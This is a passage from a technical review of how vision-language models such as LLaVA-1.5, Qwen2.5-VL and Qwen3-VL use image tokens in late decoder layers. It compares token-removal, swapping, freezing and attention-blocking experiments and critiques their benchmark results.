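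As further support for the measure, they report that LLaVA-1.5-7B did better than the full model, by 27.8% on MME and 6.1% on TextVQA, when they kept only the highest-scoring quarter of the image tokens at layer 10. They suggest that the low-scoring tokens distract the model. However, the gain may have nothing to do with distraction, because the scores depend on the correct answer. If the right answer is "yes", the procedure keeps the tokens that push the model towards "yes" and deletes those that push it towards "no", so accuracy would go up even if all those pushes were noise.

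The procedure is also ambiguous. The published formula sets the states of the other image tokens to zero, but according to the description, the researchers delete them. A position with a zero state still receives a share of the attention, so the two operations can give different results.

These problems matter less for the horizons, because Wu and colleagues also deleted all image tokens at each layer and recorded benchmark scores. That test detects information that several tokens hold jointly. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the single-token scores reach zero at about the layer where deleting all image tokens stops lowering benchmark scores, so the single-token measure seems to have missed little on these benchmarks.

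| Model | Layers | Horizon on general tasks | Horizon on text reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 16 (50%) | 24 (75%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | about 20 (71%) | about 27 (96%) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 20 (56%) | 34 (94%) |

The general tasks are MME, ScienceQA and POPE, and the text-reading tasks are TextVQA and OCRBench. The values come from the shape of the curves rather than a fixed threshold. The LLaVA value for general tasks is 15 in one part of the paper and 16 in another.

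"General tasks" is also too broad a label for three benchmarks that mostly require a rough view of the image. Fan and colleagues found that, on GQA, even layer 20 is too early for LLaVA-1.5-7B to do without image tokens. A horizon applies only to one model and one benchmark, so a researcher who wants to know whether a model can do without image tokens at layer 16 has to test it on the kind of question that matters to them.

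### Swapping image tokens between two pictures

Removing image tokens shows when a model can do without them. In *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2025) tested what information text positions get from image tokens at a particular layer by swapping the tokens between two pictures that differed in one respect.

At one layer only, they replaced the image tokens' stored keys and values with those from the second picture, so text positions read the second picture at that layer and the first picture at every other layer. If the answer changes to match the second picture, the information read at that layer must have outweighed the information read at the others.

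The main results are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers. In the text-reading task, the two pictures showed different words on a blank background. In the locating task, they showed the same object in different places, and in the counting task, they showed different numbers of an object. In the recognition task, Shi and colleagues paired a photograph of an object with a blank picture and asked the model whether the object was there.

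| Task | Most effective layer | Relative depth | Answers that changed at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 12 | 43% | 87.4% |
| Locating an object | 18 | 64% | 100.0% |
| Reading a word | 22 | 79% | 92.8% |

Swapping affected recognition most in layers 0 to 10, but it had some effect in almost all layers. For the other three tasks, the effect was large in a few neighbouring layers and small elsewhere. The layer numbers are uncertain by a layer or two, because the paper's introduction gives layers 14 to 16 for counting and layers 22 to 24 for text reading.

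The result for locating is the most convincing because it has the strictest criterion. The model had to draw a box around the object, and Shi and colleagues counted a change only if the box mostly overlapped the object's position in the second picture. For the counting and reading tasks, they accepted any change in the answer, so a swap that merely disrupted the model would also pass. Disruption is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because swaps at most other layers disrupt the model in the same way and had little effect.

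The layer for text reading is in the last third of the decoder, so the swap result is direct evidence that text positions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B read image tokens in a late layer. It doesn't show that the model needs that layer. Shi and colleagues mention that when they blanked the image tokens at a single layer instead of swapping them, the output often changed only slightly. Apparently the model can use readings from other layers to make up for a missing one, but a contradictory reading at the right layer can override them. Their claim that the other layers contribute negligibly is therefore too strong. A swap at layer 24 could fail to change the word because layer 22 had already determined it, even if the model can read text at both layers.

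Shi and colleagues then removed all image tokens from the last few layers of several models and tested the models on ordinary benchmarks. These included CV-Bench, which has questions about counting, depth and spatial relations, and ChartQA, which has questions about charts.

| Model | Image tokens present in | POPE | CV-Bench | ChartQA | OCRBench | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | all 32 layers | 86.4 | 56.2 | 22.0 | 33.0 | 47.2 |
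| | first 24 (75%) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 21.0 | 31.7 | 44.8 |
| | first 16 (50%) | 86.0 | 53.7 | 15.9 | 10.1 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | all 36 layers | 87.0 | 72.9 | 83.4 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| | first 32 (89%) | 86.9 | 72.9 | 78.6 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| | first 28 (78%) | 86.9 | 72.6 | 60.0 | 17.9 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | all 28 layers | 86.1 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 82.8 |
| | first 24 (86%) | 86.3 | 81.0 | 82.7 | 76.3 | 74.1 |
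| | first 20 (71%) | 86.2 | 80.6 | 20.5 | 5.5 | 15.3 |
| | first 16 (57%) | 79.5 | 69.1 | 17.4 | 3.7 | 13.8 |

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, layers 21 to 24 raise the TextVQA score from 15.3 to 74.1. The layer at which swapping changed the word is also in this range, so the results of two quite different tests agree. These layers add nothing on POPE or CV-Bench. The last four layers still add 8.7 points on TextVQA, which fits the horizon of about 27 that Wu and colleagues found for this model.

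The effect can also differ between tasks within a single benchmark. As Shi and colleagues removed the image tokens from more layers of Qwen2.5-VL, its accuracy on the counting and depth questions in CV-Bench fell towards chance. Accuracy on the distance and relation questions fell much less, perhaps because the model can guess many of those answers from the wording.

### Why the numbers for text reading disagree

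LLaVA-1.5-7B's TextVQA score drops from 58.2 to 52.2 in Luo and colleagues' table but from 47.2 to 18.1 in Shi and colleagues', although both remove the image tokens at the same layer. The most likely reason is that only Luo and colleagues used the standard LLaVA prompt, which lists words recognised in the image that the model can copy. The difference in starting scores fits this explanation, but neither paper confirms it.

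OCRBench scores start at similar levels in the two studies and fall sharply in both, from 31.5 to 5.2 in one and from 33.0 to 10.1 in the other. If the word list explains the gap on TextVQA, OCRBench is the better test of reading.

The list can't fully explain the conflicting results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Luo and colleagues report a score of 42.4 on OCRBench when the image tokens are removed at layer 16, while Shi and colleagues report 5.5 when they are removed at layer 20. Removing the tokens earlier should not make the model read better. On POPE, with removal at layer 16, Luo and colleagues report the lower score, 70.6 compared with 79.5 for Shi and colleagues. The two groups may have used different image sizes or counted layers differently. Both find that removing the tokens halfway through greatly impairs this model's text reading, but the exact amount is unknown.

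### What happens when a model reads text

A third approach is to find the layers where the text in a picture is easiest to erase. In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) took photographs that contained writing and made copies with the writing painted out. They computed the difference between the activations for each pair and found the few directions that accounted for most of the difference. Then they removed those directions from the model's activations at one layer and tested how well the model could still read.

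Qwen3-VL-8B was most sensitive at layer 17 of 36, where its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 42.3%. Microsoft's Phi-4 was most sensitive at layer 8 of 32, and InternVL3.5-4B at layer 2 of 36. These results seem to contradict the findings that models need image tokens until late layers when reading text. According to Wu and colleagues, InternVL3.5-8B, a larger version of InternVL3.5-4B, needs them until layer 34.

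The two experiments measure different things, however. Steinberg and Gal removed the directions from text positions as well as image tokens, so the effect at layer 17 could come partly from words that had already reached the text positions. Damage at layer 2 affects the image tokens before much of their information has moved to the text positions, so it degrades everything transferred afterward. The layer most sensitive to damage is not the last layer at which image information moves to the text positions.

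Some of the early damage also extends beyond reading. When Steinberg and Gal removed five directions at layer 2 of InternVL3.5-4B, its accuracy at counting objects fell from 78.9% to 29.2%. Removing five directions in layers 19 to 22, in the second half of the decoder, lowered text-reading accuracy by 73.2 percentage points but left counting accuracy at 78.4%. This later damage seems much more specific to reading.

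The most sensitive layer also changed with the kind of text, even within one model. In Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 36 layers, it was layer 18 for text in everyday scenes, layer 30 for OCRBench and layer 4 for infographics.

A finding by Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, may help explain why models read text in such late layers. They asked Qwen2-VL-2B to transcribe text, tables and formulas, and looked for attention heads that attend to the image patch containing the characters the model is about to write. Separately, they looked for heads that copy words from a long text prompt. The 20 highest-ranked heads from each search had 13 to 17 heads in common.

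To check whether these shared heads carry the identity of a character, the researchers used pairs of images that differed in one character. They left the attention weights unchanged and replaced only the values at the patches with that character. For running text, this moved the score difference between the two candidate tokens by 4.5 towards the second image, compared with 0.7 in randomly chosen heads. Replacing values at unrelated patches had no effect. Replacing the values at the character's patches never changed the model's top choice, so other components must contribute too.

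Reading text may therefore be a form of copying. The model can identify a street in a photograph early on, but it has to determine which word comes next before a head can copy that word from the right patches. Huangfu and colleagues show one copying head in layer 22 of 28. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because they changed heads in several layers at once and did not test how much the late ones matter.

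### Whether stronger models read the image later

Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger models use image tokens at greater depth. Their main comparison is between LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also differ in their vision encoders, language models and training data, so model strength is only one possible cause of the difference. InternVL3.5-8B fits this conclusion for text reading, where its horizon is at 94% of its depth. For general tasks, its horizon is at 56%, closer to LLaVA's 50% than to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 71%.

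Comparisons within a model family are cleaner, but the results differ between families. Qwen2.5-VL-3B keeps 76% of its TextVQA score with image tokens in only the first 89% of its layers, while the stronger 7B model keeps 89% with them in only the first 86%. The weaker Qwen model therefore depends on image tokens in later layers than the stronger one does. In the LLaVA-1.5 family, the larger model seems to depend on them in later layers. Shi and colleagues removed the image tokens from the last eight layers of both versions. The 7B model kept 95% of its TextVQA score with image tokens in only the first 75% of its layers, and the 13B model kept 92% with them in only the first 80%.

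Models in the same family give more similar results when layers are counted from the end of the decoder. Both LLaVA-1.5 models lose a few points on TextVQA without image tokens in the last eight layers, and more than half their score without them in the last 16. Both Qwen2.5-VL models lose a moderate amount without them in the last four layers, and their scores collapse without them in the last eight. With only two models per family, this could be a coincidence, but it shows that the same relative depth doesn't necessarily mean the same thing in two models. Relative depth is still the right correction for comparing layer 16 of 28 with layer 16 of 36.

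A withdrawal layer from one model is therefore only a starting guess for another. Measuring the full curve on a new model takes one evaluation per layer and no training, so there is little reason to reuse another model's layer.

### Designs that change the question

In LLaVA-1.5, all the image information enters the decoder before the first layer. In Qwen3-VL, according to Steinberg and Gal, features from blocks 8, 16 and 24 of the vision encoder enter the decoder at layers 0, 1 and 2. The earlier encoder blocks tend to preserve finer detail, so the image tokens can receive information that was missing from the decoder's input.

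Qwen3-VL adds encoder features to its image tokens in the first few layers, which affects tests of those layers. Freezing the image tokens at their input states removes both the decoder's updates and the encoder features that would have been added later. A drop in the score therefore does not establish whether the decoder needs to process image tokens. No new image features are added from layer 3 onwards, so tests of late layers can be interpreted as they are for LLaVA.

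Steinberg and Gal suggest that this staggered entry is why Qwen3-VL's most sensitive layers for text come halfway through the decoder, while Phi-4 and InternVL3.5-4B, which receive the whole image at the start, have theirs much earlier. The design may contribute, but it isn't necessary for late reading, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B has no staggered entry and still reads text in the last third of its decoder.

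The question changes more for Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta. Hannan and colleagues explain that its text positions attend to the image through separate cross-attention layers at fixed intervals, and that the decoder never updates the image vectors. This leaves only the question of which cross-attention layers the model needs.

In models without a separate vision encoder, updates to the image tokens should matter into later layers. In LLaVA-1.5, CLIP turns the patches into vectors that describe their content before the decoder starts. A decoder that receives nearly raw patches has to extract that content itself. A horizon measured on a LLaVA-style model would therefore be a poor guide to these models, even on easy questions.

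The result of corrupting a single layer in such a model depends on what the researcher corrupts. Noise added to the image tokens' running states at layer 10 carries into every later layer, so a large effect could come from what positions read at layer 10 or at any later layer. Noise added only to the image tokens' keys and values at layer 10 tests what positions read at that layer, but other layers may compensate, as Shi and colleagues' blanking experiment showed.

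In omni-modal models, which also accept sound, the result can depend on which tokens the researcher removes. If the sound comes after the image in the input, the sound tokens can attend to the image tokens and carry some of their information. Removing only the image tokens could then look harmless because the text positions still get image information through the sound tokens. Researchers could check for this by removing both kinds of token together and then each kind alone.

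## Long answers and image tokens during generation

Most of the layer-by-layer tests so far score one answer token or a short phrase. But a model may write a hundred tokens or more, and each can attend to the stored image tokens again in every layer. Suppose LLaVA-1.5-7B describes a street scene and mentions a red car only at the fiftieth token. It might predict the first word, "A", without using the image tokens in layer 28 of 32, but still need them in that layer to predict "red".

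Which layer reads the image is a separate question from which generated token needs it. A model with 32 layers that generates 100 tokens could read the image at 3,200 combinations of layer and token. Removing the image after layer 16 stops the upper 16 layers from reading it while generating any token. Removing it after 50 generated tokens stops all 32 layers from reading it, but only for the second half of the answer. A test of the first answer token covers only 32 of the 3,200 combinations.

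Later tokens can also get image information from text the model has already written. For example, the words "red car" give the colour, and the keys and values stored at "car" may contain details the text doesn't mention, such as the car's position.

### Short and long answers about the same images

Ghosh and colleagues compared how removing image tokens affects three kinds of answer about the same images: an option's letter, the letter with the answer's text, and a caption. Removing the tokens at an early layer harmed the letter-only answers least. They conclude that longer answers need image tokens in deeper layers because the model uses the image again at each generation step.

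The scoring may explain part of the difference, because a longer text has more chances to change. If removing image tokens gives each output token a 1% chance of changing, a one-token answer stays the same 99% of the time, but a 100-token caption does so only 37% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues scored captions by similarity, which penalizes small changes less, but one changed word can still alter everything the model writes after it.

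In another test, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote a summary, a caption and a chain of reasoning before their conclusion. Removing image tokens early damaged the caption most and the summary least. It also made the conclusions less accurate than direct one-token answers, so writing out the reasoning did not compensate for their loss. But a damaged explanation did not always lead to a wrong conclusion, so a test that scores only the conclusion can miss lost visual detail.

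### Tracing information through a whole answer

Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, extended attention knockout to long answers. They blocked attention in a sliding window of nine layers and measured the change in the probability of the whole answer:

change = 100 × (q^(1/n) − p^(1/n)) / p^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, p is the product of their probabilities in a normal run, and q is the same product with the mask. Taking the nth root corrects for the answer's length. The answers about charts averaged 125 tokens. If every token in an answer of that length became 5% less likely, the probability of the whole answer would fall by 99.84%, but the formula gives a change of −5%.

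The models were LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the cross-attention model Llama 3.2-11B-Vision. They answered TextVQA questions, captioned COCO photographs, and reasoned step by step about charts from ChartQA. The "last position" in these tests is the one that predicts the next token, so it moves forward as the answer grows.

As with short questions, most of the transfer from the image to the other text positions took place in the early and middle layers. Zhang and colleagues found almost no direct transfer from the image to the last position in LLaVA-1.5-13B for short questions about photographs, but Saporita and colleagues found a substantial amount in all three models when the models wrote captions. This direct transfer faded in the last layers of LLaVA-1.5-13B but continued into the final layers of the other two models. Answer length isn't the only cause, because the models also took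 information directly from the image for the short TextVQA answers.

This is good evidence that Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses image information in its late layers while it generates captions. But the window is wide for a 28-layer model, so the result cannot show exactly which late layers matter.

The formula can also hide the loss of a single detail. Suppose a mask reduces the probability of "red" to a tenth of its normal value in a 100-token caption about a red car, and leaves the probabilities of the other 99 tokens unchanged. The change for the whole caption is only −2.3%, although the model has probably lost the information about the car's colour.

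Saporita and colleagues therefore also measured individual words. In LLaVA's captions, blocking the other text positions from reading the image lowered the probability of "another" by 70% and of "of" by only 2%. But they included only the most frequent words, which leaves out many names of particular objects. A large drop also doesn't always mean that visual detail was lost. In Qwen's answers about charts, the word with the largest drop was "examine", which describes nothing in the chart. Blocking may only have changed how the model began its answers.

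For the charts, the researchers also gave each model its finished reasoning and measured only the final answer. Blocking the transfer from image to text now had almost no effect in Qwen and Llama, and a small effect in LLaVA. One of Llama's answers shows why. It first wrote two values from the chart, 879 and 676, and then gave their difference, 203. The model needed the chart to write the first two numbers but could calculate the third from the text.

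### Attention to the image at the tokens that need it

Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, designed a task that makes clear which word requires the image. They paired more than 900 photographs of fruit with unrelated arithmetic puzzles and asked the model to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle, using fixed wording. They tested two sizes each of LLaVA-OneVision, a later LLaVA model, and Qwen2.5-VL.

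Averaged over all layers and heads, attention to the image peaked at the name of the fruit and fell during the arithmetic. When the researchers reversed the order of the tasks, the peak moved with the name. When a model answered two questions about the same chart, attention to the image rose once for each answer.

Gupta and colleagues then blocked attention to the image in all layers at chosen points in the answer. They hid the image either from the current position only or from all text positions. The second method also removed the information that earlier positions had taken from the image. The table shows the percentage of fruits that each model named correctly.

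| Image hidden from | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No position | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Current position, at the fruit's name | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| All text positions, at the fruit's name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| All text positions, at the words before the name | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

Blocking the image tokens hurt performance when the models generated the fruit's name, but not when they generated the words leading up to it. Without the image, the models failed in different ways. LLaVA-OneVision-7B guessed, answering "banana" in about 62% of cases, although only 8% of the photographs showed bananas. In about 44% of cases, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered that there was no image or no relevant fruit. The smallest model often gave a noun from the puzzle, such as "money", as the name of the fruit.

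The Qwen models sometimes recovered, with answers such as "not oranges; it is a close-up of oranges", which the evaluation counted as correct. They could recover because the block lasted only one step, so later tokens could use the image again. The exact scores for the Qwen models are uncertain, because the paper's detailed breakdown for the 7B model implies about 38% correct, not 28.5%.

Qwen's input also put the puzzle and instructions before the image, unlike the order assumed so far. Those tokens could not attend to the image, so any image information in earlier text positions had to be in a few formatting markers and the words the model had already written. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, hiding the image from these positions as well lowered the score by a further 18 points. These positions may have held useful information about the fruit, although the mask may also have made the model more likely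 to deny that there was an image.

Increasing attention at the right moment also improved answers. In another task, the model had to state how two objects were arranged in a picture and how a conflicting caption described them. Increasing attention to the picture or the caption at the matching word raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy on the picture from 24.3% to 52.9%. Increasing attention to the picture throughout the answer lowered it to 15.1%.

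Each intervention covered all layers, so these results concern when the model uses image tokens during generation, not which layers use them. In a separate breakdown of the attention weights, the sharpest peaks are mainly in the late layers, though attention weights are only weak evidence of use. Averaging over generated tokens can hide such peaks. If two tokens in a hundred give the image 30% of their attention in some layer and the others give it 2%, the average is only 2.6%.

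### Removing the image partway through reasoning

In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model still needs the image after writing part of its reasoning. They stopped QVQ-72B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, at different points in its answers to mathematical questions about images. They then cleared all stored keys and values and had the model continue from the question and the text it had already written, without the image.

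Removing the image halfway through the reasoning lowered accuracy from 43.1% to 40.9%, while removing it early lowered accuracy by about 20%. The questions required the image, because Sun and colleagues had excluded the 30.9% that the model could answer without it. They also cleared the keys and values of the text, so only the written words could preserve image information. The first half of the reasoning therefore contained most of what the model needed. In some cases it may already have contained the answer, which would make the second half a weak test of whether the model still uses the image.

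In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) deleted only the image tokens' keys and values, so earlier text positions kept whatever information they had taken from the image. They tested eight models and varied time and depth separately. In the time test, they removed the image tokens from all layers after the model had generated a set number of tokens. In the depth test, they removed them from the last few layers for the whole answer. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers.

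| Benchmark | Full model | Removed at token 50 | At token 100 | At token 200 | Absent from last 5 layers | Last 10 layers | Last 15 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath | 72.3 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 52.1 |
| LogicVista | 50.9 | 34.4 | 42.9 | 49.1 | 47.5 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| MMStar | 68.0 | 64.2 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 64.5 | 57.2 |
| HallusionBench | 73.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 68.9 |

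Removing the image at token 50 hurt performance most on LogicVista, a set of visual logic puzzles, and on the mathematical questions in WeMath. By token 200, removing it made little difference. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports almost no effect after about 200 tokens, using 300 examples from each dataset.

Part of this recovery is trivial because removing image tokens at token 200 cannot affect an answer that has already ended. On HallusionBench, which tests for visual illusions and invented content, Qwen3-VL-4B's normal answers averaged only 109 tokens. The few long answers therefore have little effect on the average over all questions and need to be scored separately.

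Sammani and Deligiannis conclude from the depth test that the final layers work mainly with text. The scores mostly support this for the last five layers. But removing the image tokens from the last ten of 36 layers lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's LogicVista score by 11 points. In the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, removing them from the last 15 of 64 layers lowered the score from 51.6 to 25.7 on LogicVista and from 74.3 to 53.9 on WeMath. Image tokens in late layers can therefore matter a great deal for visual reasoning, even in a strong model.

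Sammani and Deligiannis didn't test removing the image from only the late layers partway through an answer, so it is unclear when during the answer those layers need it. If removing the image from all layers at token 200 is harmless, the late layers don't need it after that point either. But when removal at token 50 lowers the score, the loss could come from any layer. A test that isolates the late layers would delete the image tokens' keys and values in only the last ten layers, and only after token 50. Sammani and Deligiannis also scored only the final answers, so it is unclear whether the explanations lost visual details.

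Even if the model can finish without the image, the image may still contain something useful. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) found that attention to the image became negligible as reasoning went on, but that showing the image again at intervals, or inserting sentences such as "I have to look back", improved results. Removal tests show what a model needs for the answer it would normally write, which may not be the best answer it could give.

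### How to test withdrawal on long answers

A researcher should run withdrawal for the prompt alone as well as for the whole generation, which ordinary withdrawal already covers. To test the prompt alone, the researcher can block only the prompt positions from reading the image tokens in the layers after the cut, and let the generated words keep reading them. Kaduri and colleagues separated the two in a similar way in their caption experiments. If full withdrawal makes the answer worse but the prompt-only test does not, the generated words need the image in those layers.

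The researcher should separately score details that the full model mentions late in its answer. For the red car at token 50, the researcher can give both runs the same first 49 tokens and compare the probability of "red". This works only if the earlier text doesn't reveal the colour. The researcher should also let the model write the whole description freely after withdrawal and check whether it still mentions a red car, because a change in an early word can lead the model to leave out the car.

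## Freezing or replacing image-token activations in late layers

When withdrawing image tokens lowers a score, this could be because text positions lost access to the tokens or because the late layers stopped updating them. Freezing the image-token activations stops only the updates, so it can show whether the updates contribute to the answer.

### How freezing works

Suppose a researcher freezes the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B after layer 24 of 32. The model runs normally up to that layer. From then on, for every image position i,

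h(i, l) = h(i, 24) for l = 25, …, 32

while text positions receive their usual updates. In layer 30, a text position can still attend to every image token. Layer 30 computes the tokens' keys and values with its own matrices, but from their states after layer 24 instead of layer 29.

Freezing the image-token states after layer 24 doesn't change what layer 25 reads, because it reads the same states in a normal run. Layer 32's updates to these states can never affect the answer. Freezing therefore tests the updates made by layers 25 to 31.

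These updates may matter little when the image comes first, because late layers can't adapt the image tokens to the question. LLaVA-1.5 also receives no new information about the picture after the input. But late layers can still combine information from several patches, such as the letters of a word, or put it into a form that later attention heads can use more easily.

If a model's late layers use only the information that image tokens already contained when they were frozen, freezing can leave the score unchanged even though withdrawing the tokens lowers it. If freezing lowers the score but withdrawal at the same layer doesn't, the model can do without the late updates, and the frozen tokens are probably disturbing later layers that normally receive different states.

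### Freezing and withdrawal at equal cost

In *ShortV*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two interventions on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They first froze the image tokens in one layer at a time and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting output distribution and the normal one, averaged over 2,000 captioning and question-answering examples. Freezing had the smallest effects in the first layers and the deep layers. In the last layer the effect was exactly zero, which is necessarily the case, so that layer can be used to check that a freezing experiment works correctly.

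They then froze the image tokens in the 19 layers with the smallest effects. This required 55% of the full model's computation, the same as removing all image tokens at layer 16. VQAv2 is a large set of open questions about photographs, and MMStar is a multiple-choice benchmark.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Full model | Frozen in 19 layers | Withdrawn at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 76.5 | 75.7 | 66.3 |
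| GQA | 61.9 | 60.9 | 55.1 |
| MMBench | 64.1 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| MMStar | 33.7 | 33.3 | 32.8 |

On VQAv2 and GQA, the model needs access to image tokens in the second half of the decoder, but it can do without many of the updates to them. Results on the two multiple-choice benchmarks barely differ between the interventions. The comparison does not test late layers alone, because Yuan and colleagues chose the 19 layers by their effect, and these probably include some early ones.

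The difference is larger for text reading. Luo and colleagues applied the same method with 20 frozen layers, and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 28.1 on OCRBench, compared with 31.5 for the full model and 5.2 after withdrawal at layer 16. Even without those 20 updates, the image tokens evidently contain most of what the model needs for this benchmark, as long as text positions can read them.

The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were very different. When image-token updates were frozen in 20 of its 28 layers, its OCRBench score fell from 84.1 to 45.5 and its POPE score from 87.6 to 58.9. Only eight layers still updated the image tokens, so the loss probably comes from freezing earlier or middle layers. Still, the drop shows that image-token updates can't always be skipped without harming performance.

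Freezing also lowered captioning scores more than short-answer scores. When Yuan and colleagues froze 19 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, its average over seven benchmarks fell by 1%, but its captioning score on Flickr30K fell from 74.9 to 71.3. With 24 layers frozen, the captioning score was 64.2.

### Large updates with little effect

Luo and colleagues wanted to know which updates to the image tokens reach the answer. Let V(l) stand for the states of all image tokens after layer l, and let ΔV(l) = V(l) − V(l−1) be the update that layer l makes. They computed three quantities for each layer:

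magnitude = ‖ΔV(l)‖

influence = ‖J(l) ΔV(l)‖

efficiency = influence / magnitude

The double bars denote the length of a vector. J(l) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final state at the last prompt position with respect to V(l). Multiplying it by the update gives a first-order estimate of how much the final state would change if the update were removed.

Suppose layer 14 makes an update of length 10 that shifts the final state by 0.2, and layer 30 makes one of length 40 that shifts it by 0.1. The later update is four times as large, but its efficiency (shift divided by length) is 0.0025, compared with 0.02 for the earlier one.

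For LLaVA-1.5-7B, J(l) would have 4,096 × 576 × 4,096 entries, nearly ten billion for each layer. Luo and colleagues therefore drew a random vector r with 4,096 numbers and computed

g = r · J(l) ΔV(l)

which takes only one backward pass through the model. If the entries of r are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of g² over many draws equals the squared influence. No correct answers are necessary for this.

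In LLaVA-1.5-7B, magnitude rose sharply after layer 24 of 32 on both GQA and TextVQA, while influence and efficiency kept falling. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same pattern. The low influence is good evidence against Mann and colleagues' view that LLaVA-1.5-7B connects vision to language in its last few layers.

Part of the decline is inevitable, because an update made in a later layer has fewer layers after it that can use it. For the same reason, cosine similarity overstated the importance of deep layers in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

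The influence is also only an estimate. A derivative describes small changes, and the late updates are large, so the estimate may be least accurate in the late layers. It covers one layer at a time and only the state that predicts the first answer token. Several small influences could add up, and even a small shift could change the answer from "red" to "blue". Luo and colleagues scaled each curve separately, so the published curves do not show the absolute size of the late influence. Freezing the image-token activations in all the late layers together avoids most of these problems.

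### Freezing after layer 24

Luo and colleagues froze the image tokens of both models after layer 24 and left the computation at text positions unchanged.

| Model | Image tokens | GQA | POPE | TextVQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | Updated in every layer | 61.9 | 85.9 | 58.2 | 69.5 |
| | Frozen after layer 24 | 61.1 | 86.4 | 57.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (36 layers) | Updated in every layer | 61.6 | 89.1 | 80.0 | 94.4 |
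| | Frozen after layer 24 | 61.3 | 88.9 | 80.1 | 94.4 |

The updates in the last quarter of LLaVA-1.5-7B and the last third of Qwen3-VL-8B contribute very little to these scores. The largest loss is one point on TextVQA, or about 50 of its 5,000 questions.

The LLaVA result is weak evidence about whether late layers read image tokens, because this model also loses little performance when the tokens are removed at about the same depth. Fan and colleagues removed them from layer 26 onward and got 61.91 on GQA, slightly more than the 61.1 with frozen tokens. The two groups may have evaluated the model differently, but the higher score without image tokens would make sense if frozen tokens slightly disturb the late layers.

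Sammani and Deligiannis found that Qwen3-VL-8B lost 11 points on the visual puzzles in LogicVista without image tokens in its last ten layers, so it uses them late for some tasks. Luo and colleagues tested removing image tokens only at layer 16. If removing them after layer 24 also lowered the model's TextVQA score, then combined with their freezing results, this would show that text positions read image tokens in the last third of the decoder but need only what those tokens contained at layer 24. Their freezing table also lacks OCRBench and captions, the tasks where freezing is most likely to lower scores.

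Freezing many more layers severely hurts performance. Qwen3-VL-8B's GQA score fell from 61.6 to 26.8 with 28 of 36 layers frozen. Luo and colleagues also skipped only the attention update or only the feed-forward update at image positions in 28 layers.

| Qwen3-VL-8B, 28 of 36 layers changed | GQA | POPE | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 61.6 | 89.1 | 82.8 |
| No attention update at image positions | 53.6 | 78.6 | 11.2 |
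| No feed-forward update at image positions | 59.6 | 89.3 | 61.7 |
| Neither update | 26.8 | 57.1 | 20.0 |

Without attention updates, image tokens can't exchange information with one another in those layers, and the model can hardly read text. This fits the idea that the model has to combine neighbouring patches to identify a word. The intervention affects 28 layers, so it must include layers well before the last third. It therefore doesn't contradict the finding that freezing image tokens after layer 24 is harmless.

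In another experiment, they skipped one or both parts of the image-token update in each of the last 20 layers, depending on which part mattered less there. TextVQA fell from 80.1 to 77.4 and OCRBench from 82.8 to 78.8. Freezing the image tokens completely in the last 12 layers did not lower TextVQA, so the drop on TextVQA probably comes from skipping updates in layers 17 to 24.

### Inserting earlier states into later layers

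Ghosh and colleagues tested whether image-token states from different layers are interchangeable in LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They paused each model at a later layer, replaced its image-token states with those from an earlier layer, and kept the text states. They then ran the remaining layers, which could still update the image tokens, unlike in freezing.

The captions stayed close in meaning to the originals, with a similarity near 1, however far apart the two layers were. Short answers to questions also changed little. When the researchers instead replaced the text states with earlier ones, the outputs got worse as the distance between the layers grew.

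This is useful evidence because three model families gave the same result, but the measures are coarse. A caption about a "blue car" can be very similar in meaning to one about a "red car", so the similarity score might barely change if the model lost the colour. For questions, the researchers compared each answer with the model's own original answer, so a wrong guess that stayed the same counted as agreement.

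The layer that receives the earlier states also matters. Near the end of the decoder, even very different states might barely change the output, so cases where early states enter a middle layer are more informative.

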